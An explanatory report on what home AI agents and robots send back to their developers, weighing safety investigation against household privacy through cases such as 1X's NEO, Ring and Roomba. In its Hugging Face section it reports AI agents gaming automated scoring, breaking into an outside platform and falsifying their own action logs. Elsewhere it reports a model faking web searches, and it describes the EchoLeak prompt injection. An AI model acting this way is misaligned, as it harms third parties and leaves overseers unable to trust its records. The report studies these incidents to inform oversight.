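# Developer Telemetry from Consumer AI Agents: Safety Oversight and Household Privacy

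## What do AI agents in the home send back to their developers?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or moving objects, with little step-by-step instruction. A home agent is one that a household uses. It may be a program with access to the family's email, a voice assistant in a speaker, or a robot with cameras in its head. The company that builds the agent is its developer. If a different company runs the agent and offers it to users, that company is the operator. Microsoft, for instance, has built OpenAI's models into its own products.

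Many connected products automatically send data, called telemetry, back to their makers while people use them. Telemetry from a home agent can range from a count of crashes to video of the kitchen. Developers want it because some faults only appear once an agent is working with real people's accounts and belongings. Households have reason to be wary, because a record of what an agent did in a home is largely a record of what the people there did, asked for and own. The dispute over whether developers should receive such records is about safety and privacy, but much of it depends on technical facts about what agents send.

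### Where the agent runs

The most important of those facts is which computer the agent runs on. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in terms of its inputs and outputs. Inputs are what the agent receives, such as a user's instructions, a document it opens or a reply from a website. Outputs are what it produces, including actions such as a request to an airline's booking system. If a company runs the agent on its own servers, those servers must receive the inputs before the agent can use them, and they also produce the outputs. The company can therefore see both by default, though it may choose not to keep them.

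By 2024, OpenAI let users build custom software agents that could browse the web and access Google Drive. When someone asks such an agent to find an insurance policy in the family's files, the policy's text goes to the company that runs the model, whether or not anyone there reads it. Other companies involved receive much less. An airline, for example, receives the booking that the agent makes on its website but not the rest of the conversation.

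A household can also download a model and run it on its own computer. The developer then sees nothing unless it has written the software to report back, though outside services still see their own transactions with the agent, as an airline does when the agent books a flight. Many products will combine the two arrangements, with a model on the device and a connection to the company's servers. An outsider can't learn much about what the developer of such a product receives from where the model runs, and has to ask what the developer chose to send.

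Developers can also receive data without storing it. An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs and outputs, which investigators can use to reconstruct events afterwards. Real-time monitoring automatically checks an agent's behaviour as it happens and need not store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without anyone keeping a copy of the chat. Such a check only catches what it can recognise immediately, so it suits clear rules, like a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. It works badly for harm that builds up over weeks, because detecting that requires logs, which someone may need to keep for a long time.

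By 2024 some cloud providers offered language models with live checks for abuse but no logging, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Chan and colleagues mainly have in mind business customers with trade secrets to protect.

### Four levels of data

Operational telemetry is the least revealing kind of data that these agents send back. It covers technical details such as error types, software versions and session lengths, with no record of what anyone said or did. Meta's *Telemetry* (2026), a page for outside programmers whose phone apps connect to the company's AI glasses, lists what Meta collects: device identifiers, firmware versions, session durations, error types and flags for success or failure. When an app streams from the glasses' camera, Meta also logs the resolution, video format and duration in seconds, but the page does not list the images themselves.

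This data is modest, but it isn't anonymous. Device identifiers and session times together can show that a particular pair of glasses had its camera on for twenty minutes on Tuesday evening. Collection is on by default, and the setting that turns it off is in each app's configuration files. The app's programmer can change it, but that page lists no such setting for the person wearing the glasses.

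Another kind of data is the record of a single incident. Meta's crash reports include a very small one, the names of the last few events before an app crashed. A robot could capture more detail through event-triggered recording, in which it constantly overwrites a short record of its movements and saves it only when a defined event, such as a fall, occurs. This method is attractive because it usually leaves no record, but someone has to guess in advance which events matter.

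A full action log records everything the agent did, in order, including which tools it used, what they returned, and perhaps what it wrote to its memory or how it reasoned about the task. Chan and colleagues note that software frameworks for building agents already log some of this. The detail can range from a summary to every step. Incident records and action logs are both forms of behavioural telemetry, meaning data on what the agent did, which tools it used and under what circumstances.

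Raw content means the conversations, audio, video and documents themselves. If a robot broke a glass while emptying the dishwasher, its developer would receive roughly the following at each level.

| Level | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|
| Operational telemetry | The software version, a "grip error" code, a session length of 18 minutes |
| Record of a single incident | Hand position, grip force and current command for the ten seconds around the break |
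| Full action log | Every step of the evening's chores, including which cupboards the robot opened and who asked it to |
| Raw content | Video of the kitchen, with the voices of whoever was in it |

In practice, these categories of data overlap. If an agent sends an email, a full log of that action will contain the email. Chan and colleagues point out that logs may count as personal data when an agent can read a person's files. A promise to collect "only actions" therefore means little unless the developer says how much of each action it records.

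### What the data is for

Developers can use the same record for different purposes, and companies tend to mention several of them together. Safety means finding out when agents do something dangerous. Repair means fixing a particular household's unit. Product improvement means learning which features people use and where they give up. Model training means using the records as examples to train the next version of the AI. Advertising means using what the developer knows about a household to sell it things.

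Repair, safety work and training call for different data. To repair a robot, an engineer needs the error history of one machine and can delete it when the machine works again. Safety work often needs the same small fact from many homes and has little need for names. Training needs the most data, and it requires raw content because a robot learns a chore from video matched with the movements that accomplished it. Training is also the hardest use to reverse. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer and former head of the internet bureau at the New York Attorney General's office, says that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, undoing it is "virtually impossible".

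Meta says it collects telemetry from its glasses for reliability, performance monitoring, troubleshooting and product improvement, which fall under repair and improvement in the terms above. It lists neither safety nor advertising. Other companies separate their purposes less clearly; the maker of the home robot discussed below, for example, mentions safety and training in the same sentence.

### One robot, step by step

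NEO is a humanoid robot from 1X that costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Its product page, *NEO*, lists two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras running at 90 hertz, four microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. If both cameras deliver full frames at that rate, they produce about 1.6 billion pixels a second. An ordinary home connection could not carry that uncompressed, so any video that leaves the house must be compressed or only part of what the cameras capture.

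Household data need not leave the home for NEO to function, at least for simple tasks. The robot carries a powerful Nvidia chip, and 1X describes the language model that handles conversation as built in. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reports that NEO makes its basic decisions locally, without a constant link to a data centre. NEO is thus one of the in-between cases, where the hardware permits privacy but how much the household gets depends on the company's choices.

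The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a robot that recognises when someone is addressing it and responds only when appropriate. To do that, the robot has to process at least some speech not meant for it. The announcement does not explain what happens to that speech afterwards. It does promise a memory that carries over between conversations, so some record of what people say must persist somewhere.

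NEO is also a voice assistant, and some 1X employees use it for little else. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a company video in which somebody asks a detached NEO head, a factory reject, to pick a film. The head works through the Apple TV menus and starts *The Lord of the Rings*. Other employees have connected such heads to the rest of their houses. The spoken request is raw content, and the steps through the menus would make an action log. The head has cameras, microphones and an internet connection, so it could send either one.

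The feature that has drawn the most attention is Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee sees through the robot's cameras. 1X says that NEO works autonomously by default and that the owner can schedule an expert for a chore it doesn't know. In a typical session, the owner picks a task and a time in the app. At that time, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset connects to the robot and uses its cameras and body to do the chore, as Fortune (2026) described for jobs like vacuuming or cleaning the bathroom. A ring on the robot's head lights up while the session is active. The session becomes a training example for the AI.

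These sessions may not be exceptional. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried the robot in 2025, an employee controlled it for every task. Børnich, who founded and runs 1X, has acknowledged that operators will do much of the work at first.

Owners have several controls over a session. The robot's operators take over only on request, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that owners can also set the times when a takeover may happen and mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as no-go zones, which NEO will not enter under remote control. A no-go zone restricts where the robot walks, but the reports don't address whether it also blanks the view through an open bedroom door.

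Face blurring is the least settled of the protections. Ynetnews reported a promise to blur the faces of anyone who doesn't want to appear on video, while Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* described blurring only as something NEO could potentially do. How well blurring protects people depends heavily on where it happens. 1X never has the unblurred faces if the robot blurs them before transmitting anything, but the company may still hold the clear video if software blurs them only on the employee's screen.

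All of this depends on a broader consent from buyers. According to Компьютерра, Børnich has said that the first buyers must accept that an employee will see them and their home through the cameras. Ynetnews quotes his explanation: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". He also describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which an owner who gives up more data gets a more capable robot.

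1X also offers an opt-out, but read literally, it covers only the use of data to improve NEO. In its FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, the company says it uses data from "real world tasks" to build NEO's basic intelligence and to improve its abilities and safety. It says it does not sell this data or use it to build profiles of owners, and that people who don't want to help improve NEO can always opt out. It does not say that the robot then stops sending data, and an owner who wants help with the laundry will still have to let an employee see the laundry room. It also doesn't separate training from safety, so an owner who objects to training might have to opt out of safety work as well.

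In late 2026, this seems to affect few homes outside those of the company's own staff. 1X opened orders in October 2025 and promised first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States. According to Oitzman in the trade publication *The Robot Report*, the first year's production sold out within five days, but the robots coming off the Hayward line were going to research and to testing in employees' homes. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, Børnich wrote that the company would expand that testing and keep working on the product until it was ready for a general audience. On November 3, 2026, Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" and noted the chief executive's promise to get it into homes before the end of the year. A few early deliveries could have gone unnoticed.

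There is no sign that the terms have changed since the launch. The Компьютерра article, from late October 2026, lists the same protections that reporters described a year earlier: permission, a scheduled time, blurring, no-go rooms and the lit ring. But it relies partly on older coverage and a seller's blog, so it is weak evidence that 1X has kept the terms the same.

The company's formal commitments cover less than its FAQ. The version of 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) dated October 27, one day before the launch, is about the website, orders and marketing. It covers payment details, browsing activity and cookies, but does not list video or audio from a robot among the kinds of data. It allows 1X to share personal information with advertising partners and to transfer that information if someone buys the company.

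## What can developers learn from telemetry that testing misses?

1X is trying out NEO in its employees' homes before selling it widely, and other developers also test their agents before release. The argument for telemetry is that customers will use an agent in ways that nobody tested. Chan and colleagues point out that users connect agents to new tools, give them their own instructions and build other software around them, so two copies of the same system can behave quite differently. One family's agent may have access to a shared calendar, a grocery account and the front-door lock, while a neighbor's copy only reads email. A developer can test the calendar and the lock separately, but it probably hasn't tested whether the agent would unlock the door because a teenager typed "plumber, 3 pm" into the calendar.

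Some harms take a long time to appear, or are too small to notice in any one home. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents might subtly favour their own developers, much as large online platforms have favoured their own products. Such a shopping agent might pay forty cents too much for washing powder, which no family would notice but which would stand out as a pattern across 100,000 homes. But the company that holds the records also profits from this fault, so telemetry would only help if somebody outside the company could check it.

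Other faults involve many agents at once. Chan and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another in a destabilising loop. Home agents built on the same model share its weaknesses and may all respond to an event in the same way. If 100,000 of them start charging family cars the minute electricity gets cheaper, they may strain the local grid even though each one is working correctly. Neither a test of one agent nor the log of one home can reveal this problem.

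### How long a rare fault stays hidden

Testing can miss even a simple fault if it is rare enough. Suppose an agent has a probability p of making a particular dangerous mistake on any given day. The chance of n agent-days passing without the mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a developer must observe about 3/p agent-days to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

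For a mistake that happens once in 10 million agent-days, that means 30 million agent-days. If 100,000 homes use the agent and all of them report, the developer reaches that total in 300 days. If only a fifth report, it takes 1,500 days, or just over four years. A laboratory running 100 units every day would need about 820 years.

| Rate of the mistake | 100 test units | 20,000 reporting homes | 100,000 reporting homes |
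|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 agent-days | 300 days | 1.5 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million agent-days | 82 years | 150 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million agent-days | 820 years | 1,500 days | 300 days |

At the lowest rate in the table, 100,000 homes would have one mistake every 100 days on average. Over the 1,500 days they would have about 15, of which 12 would occur in homes that send no data. Mistakes that rare would matter little if the robot dropped a mug, but they would be serious if it left the gas on.

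These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the record captures the mistake, somebody recognises it, the homes that report resemble those that opt out, and the software stays the same. A developer that releases a new version every month collects only 3 million agent-days on each, even if every home reports. Its chance of seeing a one-in-10-million mistake in a given version is then 26%, or 6% if a fifth of homes report. But developers don't need the whole fleet to find common faults. Three hundred volunteers could probably expose a one-in-10,000 mistake in 100 days.

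### What an investigator needs

A developer can count mistakes using only operational telemetry, provided the software registers them as errors. Explaining a mistake requires a much fuller record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what that record should contain, drawing on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace accidents back through a chain of causes.

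Suppose a father asks an agent to buy four bottles of detergent and it buys forty. The developer may have released an update that handles numbers badly, which Ezell and colleagues would class as a system factor. The shop may sell detergent only in packs of ten and mention this in small print, which would be a contextual factor. Or the page may have been clear and the agent misread it, which they would call a cognitive error. These causes can combine, since a badly designed agent is more likely to misread a confusing page.

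To tell them apart, an investigator needs the father's exact request, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the shop's page as the agent received it, the model's written reasoning, every action it took, and the contents of the shopping basket before and after. The software version and a list of recent changes help show whether the problem began with an update. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records of inputs and outputs by default, with times, locations and anonymised identifiers for the user and session. Such records are close to raw content. An incident report for outsiders can leave out the personal details, but the developer would still hold them.

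The written reasoning is especially useful, though it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. In 2025, outside researchers disclosed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or had identified them and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the reasoning and the output to know which fault occurred and whether Microsoft's fix addressed it.

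Developers also have to decide how long to keep such logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage rules. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend a default period that the developer extends if an investigation begins. They also recommend longer storage for agents that can spend a user's money or help with financial decisions.

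A 30-day limit works well if somebody recognises the problem quickly, but that is difficult when faults are rare. In the example above, 100,000 homes produce one mistake every 100 days on average, so there is about a three-in-four chance that the developer has deleted the log of one case before the next occurs. Unless someone has marked the first case as serious, the developer will then have nothing to compare the second with. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can arrange for the company to store nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

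Even good logs would leave some problems unsolved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies have no standard way to sort incidents by severity. They also have no widely used system for collecting near misses, such as a robot catching a kettle just before it tips over, although older high-risk industries collect these routinely. The paper reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers, and only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them, though companies may do more than they publish. The evidence may also be spread across several companies. In the detergent case, the developer has the reasoning, the shop has the order and the bank has the payment.

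### The Hugging Face break-in

One of the most detailed public examples of what logs can reveal comes from a test environment rather than a home. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test.

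The logs suggested a different motive. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. They found that some tasks in the test were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scoring, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Guarding the answers more closely would not have changed that motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have weakened it.

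About 1,200 agents used the message board, which OpenAI had never meant to exist, and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers reconstructed what happened by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A single transcript would not have been enough, because some agents took on assignments from others and then passed parts of them along. An investigator with only one agent's log might have seen just a request and a helpful response. This supports the argument that some faults are visible only in logs from many agents, although these agents worked in conditions quite unlike a household's.

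The records also had flaws. Many transcripts were missing some activity, and about 7% were partly false because the agents had developed a way to make one command appear in the record while they ran another. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique but could not rule out subtler ones. A home robot's log is therefore much better evidence if the robot cannot alter it.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. METR describes the model's analysis as often unreliable. In one case it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. The work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. A developer might pay that to investigate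 a serious accident, but not every minor one.

OpenAI had also received warnings before the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. More data would not have solved that problem, because someone at the developer has to read the alerts and have the authority to stop the product.

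### Evidence from consumer products

Clear public examples from consumer products are harder to find, and the better documented ones involve chat assistants and coding tools rather than robots. In one, GPT-5.1, a model behind ChatGPT, used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, according to an OpenAI passage reposted by Jayjader, a user of the forum site Lemmy. A bug in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser. Users who got the right sum would have had little reason to complain, but OpenAI discovered the behaviour by testing the model on material from real conversations. The company says it went on to make up most of the model's deception after release.

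In another case, people noticed the fault and the developer used data to find the cause. The Deep Feed (2026) reported that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI found that two-thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic that used a personality setting called "Nerdy". Relative to traffic, mentions were about 80 times as common there as elsewhere. The company retired the setting in March 2026. This fault was harmless, but the same comparison could trace a dangerous behavior to one setting or software version. If the software can do the counting without sending the conversations, developers need to receive only a count for each group of users.

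Anthropic's experience suggests that telemetry does not always catch faults first. The company runs its models on its own servers but still needed users to tell it that something was wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes affecting products that included its coding agent, Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent for general computer work. Each change had reached different users at different times, so the symptoms looked unrelated, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Some customers told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

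An earlier case shows more directly how privacy can slow a repair. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that its tests had missed three bugs, partly because its model, Claude, often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations, particularly those that users had not reported. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that this kept engineers from the interactions they needed "to identify or reproduce bugs". The engineers eventually found the bugs, but the restrictions delayed them. A delay would matter more if the product were a robot whose faulty grip could make it drop a hot pan.

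### Missed faults and false alarms

No developer can have people read millions of sessions, so developers need automatic monitors to select sessions for review, but these monitors miss things. When METR used AI to search the Hugging Face transcripts for falsified commands, the search missed several cases, including tampering by the agent that had set up the main message board. The researchers think this was mostly because the tampering was complicated and ran in the background.

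False alarms are a problem even for an accurate monitor, because harmful sessions are so rare. Suppose home agents handle 10 million sessions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. If a monitor catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags about 10,000 harmless sessions, and only about one flag in a thousand is real. At five minutes per flag, checking them would take more than 100 people working eight hours a day. Each false alarm might also let a stranger see what an innocent household was doing.

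A second check that clears 99% of the innocent flagged sessions and keeps the harmful ones would leave about 100 false alarms, which a small team could handle. Sidhu and colleagues describe developers doing something similar, with fast filters during a session, slower checks afterwards and periodic reviews of stored logs. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. It also requires the developer to keep at least the flagged sessions for a while, which gives up part of the privacy that real-time monitoring offers.

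Raising the threshold for an alert gives reviewers fewer alerts to check but lets more harmful sessions through. Sidhu and colleagues treat the balance between missed incidents and reviewer fatigue as an open problem. A developer of home agents might reasonably set different thresholds for different actions, accepting many false alarms about an unlocked door but very few about a shopping list.

### Complaints, staged release and outside testing

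The simplest substitute for telemetry is to ask people to report problems, which can work surprisingly well. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents it examined in AI cloud services. Reporting also gives the household control over what it shares. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation's identifier to a problem report, so staff can find the relevant log without searching through anyone else's. The owner of a home robot could release the ten seconds around a fall and keep the rest of the evening private.

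Complaints depend on someone noticing, however. An owner will see a broken glass but may never learn that the agent forwarded a private email. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI to review millions of conversations. Those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models, but users seemed unable to notice some of the faults. Such automated reviews, like those of Anthropic's Clio system, find faults that nobody would report. Manufacturers can be slow to learn of even grave accidents, as Ford was with fatal crashes involving its cars. Complaints are thus a better substitute for telemetry about physical breakages than about what an agent does inside a family's accounts.

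Staged release means giving a new version to a small group before everyone else. If testing misses a common fault, it affects 1,000 homes instead of 100,000. A month in 1,000 homes yields 30,000 agent-days, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that happens once in 10,000 agent-days. For the one-in-10-million mistake, the chance is only 0.3%. The developer still has to learn about faults in those homes, so staged release limits how many people send data but doesn't remove the need for it. It can also make faults harder to trace if several changes reach different groups at once, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

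Outside testers need no household data. They are particularly good at finding ways to attack a system, such as EchoLeak, because they can try tricks that ordinary users never would. Eight of the 11 developers in the review by Sidhu and colleagues explicitly offer rewards for such discoveries. But a tester who finds a flaw can't tell how often it causes harm in real homes. Outsiders also tend to look for flaws that someone could exploit, while many household accidents will involve no attacker.

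OpenAI has tried to bring some of the advantages of telemetry into testing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company replays real conversations with a new model in place of the old one, checks the answers for faults, and estimates how common those faults will be after release. It tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 it made the predictions before seeing the results. Those predictions were informative, and better than estimates from conversations chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The main difficulty is simulating tools realistically. If the new model takes a different action from the old one, the developer has to work out how a bank's website, for example, would have responded. For a robot, it would have to simulate a kitchen as well. The method also needs real conversations, so some users have to let the company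 keep theirs.

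## What does telemetry cost a household?

When a developer asks to keep a household's data, one person usually answers for everyone. The buyer of a home robot taps "agree" in an app, but the buyer's children, guests and cleaner never see the request. Because NEO listens for people addressing it, even a guest who ignores the robot may end up in its data.

Domestic workers are in an especially weak position to object. In *Bystanders' Privacy*, Bernd, Abu-Salma and Frik (2020) interviewed nannies and parents about smart-home devices, and stressed that a nanny works in somebody else's home and that her employer has more power. A nanny who asks her employer to unplug a camera might lose her job. In some countries, data protection law gives bystanders rights over data about them, but they first have to learn that a company has it.

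An agent's records are also more personal than those of most household devices. A thermostat mainly logs temperature, while an agent's log can include the family's appointments, concerns raised by the school and disputes with the insurance company. It can also include information about people outside the household. If a sister emails the family about her divorce and the agent summarises the message, the log will mention her divorce, though she may not know that the family has an agent.

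### What activity times reveal

Operational telemetry contains no words or pictures, but it can still reveal when a house is empty because it often contains times. Suppose a family uses its agent six times a day on average, at random moments, and never uses it while travelling. On a day when the family is home, the chance of no use at all is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. If the family is away on 5% of days, then after a day with no sessions there is roughly a 95% chance that the house was empty. Real families' habits are messier, but a developer has months of data from which to learn them.

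*Occupancy Detection from Electricity Consumption Data* (Kleiminger et al., 2013) tested a similar inference with electricity meters. The researchers recorded the power use of five households for about eight months, noted when people were at home, and trained standard software to tell an occupied house from an empty one. The software was right more than 80% of the time, though a program that always answered "occupied" would also do well for a family that seldom goes out. Agent telemetry may be a clearer signal than electricity use, because an agent's session often starts when somebody wants something, while a meter also records appliances like the fridge that run when nobody is home.

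Encryption doesn't fully hide such patterns either. In *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster observed the encrypted internet traffic of four devices, including a sleep monitor and an Amazon Echo speaker, without reading its contents. The sleep monitor's traffic jumped when its user went to bed and got up. An internet provider could have worked out when that person slept from the amount of data alone, and the device's maker would have known much more.

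A change in routine can be an early sign of illness. At TigerPlace, a housing complex for older people in Missouri, Rantz and colleagues used motion and bed sensors to alert nurses to such changes. The residents had reason to want their nurses to know when they might be ill. If a robot's session times revealed the same changes, the information would go to a technology company, which might pass it on, as General Motors did when it sold its customers' driving data.

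### Staff and contractors

Household data can do harm without leaving the company if someone who works there looks at it for the wrong reasons. Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, makes video doorbells and indoor cameras. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Ring over its handling of customers' video. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could once watch every customer's recordings, even if their work didn't require it. For example, an engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could open footage from inside bedrooms.

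In the summer of 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom". Ring had no technical means of detecting this. A colleague reported him, and her supervisor first told her that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. If engineers regularly look at customers' video to improve a product, a supervisor can easily mistake spying for work.

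Other incidents followed, including one in 2018 in which an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings without her consent. By February 2019 most staff needed a customer's permission to view private videos, but the FTC alleged that Ring still did not know how often people had misused their access before then. A developer that receives video from homes would therefore need rules about who may open it and a reliable record of which employees did and why.

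Amazon settled the case while denying that it had broken the law. EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023), by a US privacy organisation, describes a proposed order under which the company would pay $5.8 million and delete any models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Deleting a whole model is one way to avoid the problem Kathleen McGee raised about removing one person's data after training, but it is expensive and doesn't help the women whose videos the employee had already watched.

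On the same day, the FTC announced a separate case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The agency alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. The recordings were useful for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon again denied breaking the law, and agreed to pay $25 million. Keeping transcripts of conversations that families thought they had deleted harmed those families even if nobody spied on a child.

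Contractors were also responsible for the best-known leak from a household robot. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum recorded video in the homes of people who had agreed to help develop it. Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* (2022) that workers in Venezuela who labeled objects in the footage to train AI had shared some of the images in private online groups, including on Facebook. One image showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a boy lying on a hallway floor.

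According to Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, the company replied that the people using these vacuums had signed agreements to send recordings back for training. Mozilla's reviewers doubted that those people knew other humans would look at the recordings. iRobot had also told testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the rooms where the robot worked. A family could perhaps do that for a vacuum that runs for half an hour, but not for a robot meant to help around the house all day. The incident involved test units rather than ordinary customers' vacuums, so it is most relevant to robots like NEO that developers are now trying out in employees' homes.

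### Intruders

In February 2026 a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his vacuum's credentials also worked for nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. He could receive their live camera feeds, microphone audio, home maps and status data.

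Azdoufal was not trying to break in, but someone else with the same credentials could have watched and said nothing. DJI was still fixing some of the flaws when TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* covered the incident. The case also shows that a promise not to store data gives a household only limited protection, because video can be intercepted live as it passes through the company's servers. A robot that sent only error codes would have exposed much less.

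Ring's customers had a more common security problem. Attackers tried to log in to their accounts with passwords taken from other websites or by guessing simple ones. The FTC alleged that this compromised the accounts of more than 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020. Ring began offering a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, in May 2019, but fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year. Some attackers used the cameras' speakers to insult or threaten the people inside, including children.

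These cases combine two risks that a developer could separate. A robot can send information out of a home without a connection that lets someone move it or speak through it. A service like 1X's Expert Mode does need such a connection while an employee is working, but the robot's telemetry could travel by another route, so that someone who broke into the telemetry system could not also operate the robot's hands.

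### Courts

A court can force a company to keep data that it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, reports that on May 13, 2025, a judge ordered the company to start preserving potentially relevant output, including temporary chats. OpenAI had previously deleted such material after 30 days.

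According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paying ChatGPT users and most business customers who built products on OpenAI's models. It excluded the ChatGPT versions for large companies and universities. The people whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had probably never heard of it.

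OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but the company said the following month that it was still storing some data from April to September in a restricted system. In a related dispute, a federal court on January 5, 2026 upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the earlier ruling had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs.

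De-identification removes names and similar details. This protects people substantially when lawyers are searching for copied news articles, but it works less well for a home agent's log, where a school, a street and a child's medical appointment might together identify one family. OpenAI said the order to keep deleted chats did not affect business customers for whom it had agreed to store nothing, so developers have good reason to prefer live checks to stored logs where they can.

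### Police

Police have sought data from household devices for years. After a man died in a hot tub in Arkansas in 2015, investigators wanted recordings from the homeowner's Amazon Echo. Amazon resisted until the homeowner, whom prosecutors had charged with murder, agreed to release them. Investigators also cited data from his water meter, which he had presumably never expected to be used against him. It showed heavy use in the middle of the night, and they suggested that he had been washing away evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2017.

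In that case the police asked a company for data, but it is harder to decide when a company should go to the police on its own. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia, and the company closed it. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people, most of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI did not contact the Canadian police until after the killings.

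Survivors allege that OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI disputes parts of these claims. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the company's threshold for telling the police at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for AI that reviewers had not found planning that met this threshold (O'Leary, 2026).

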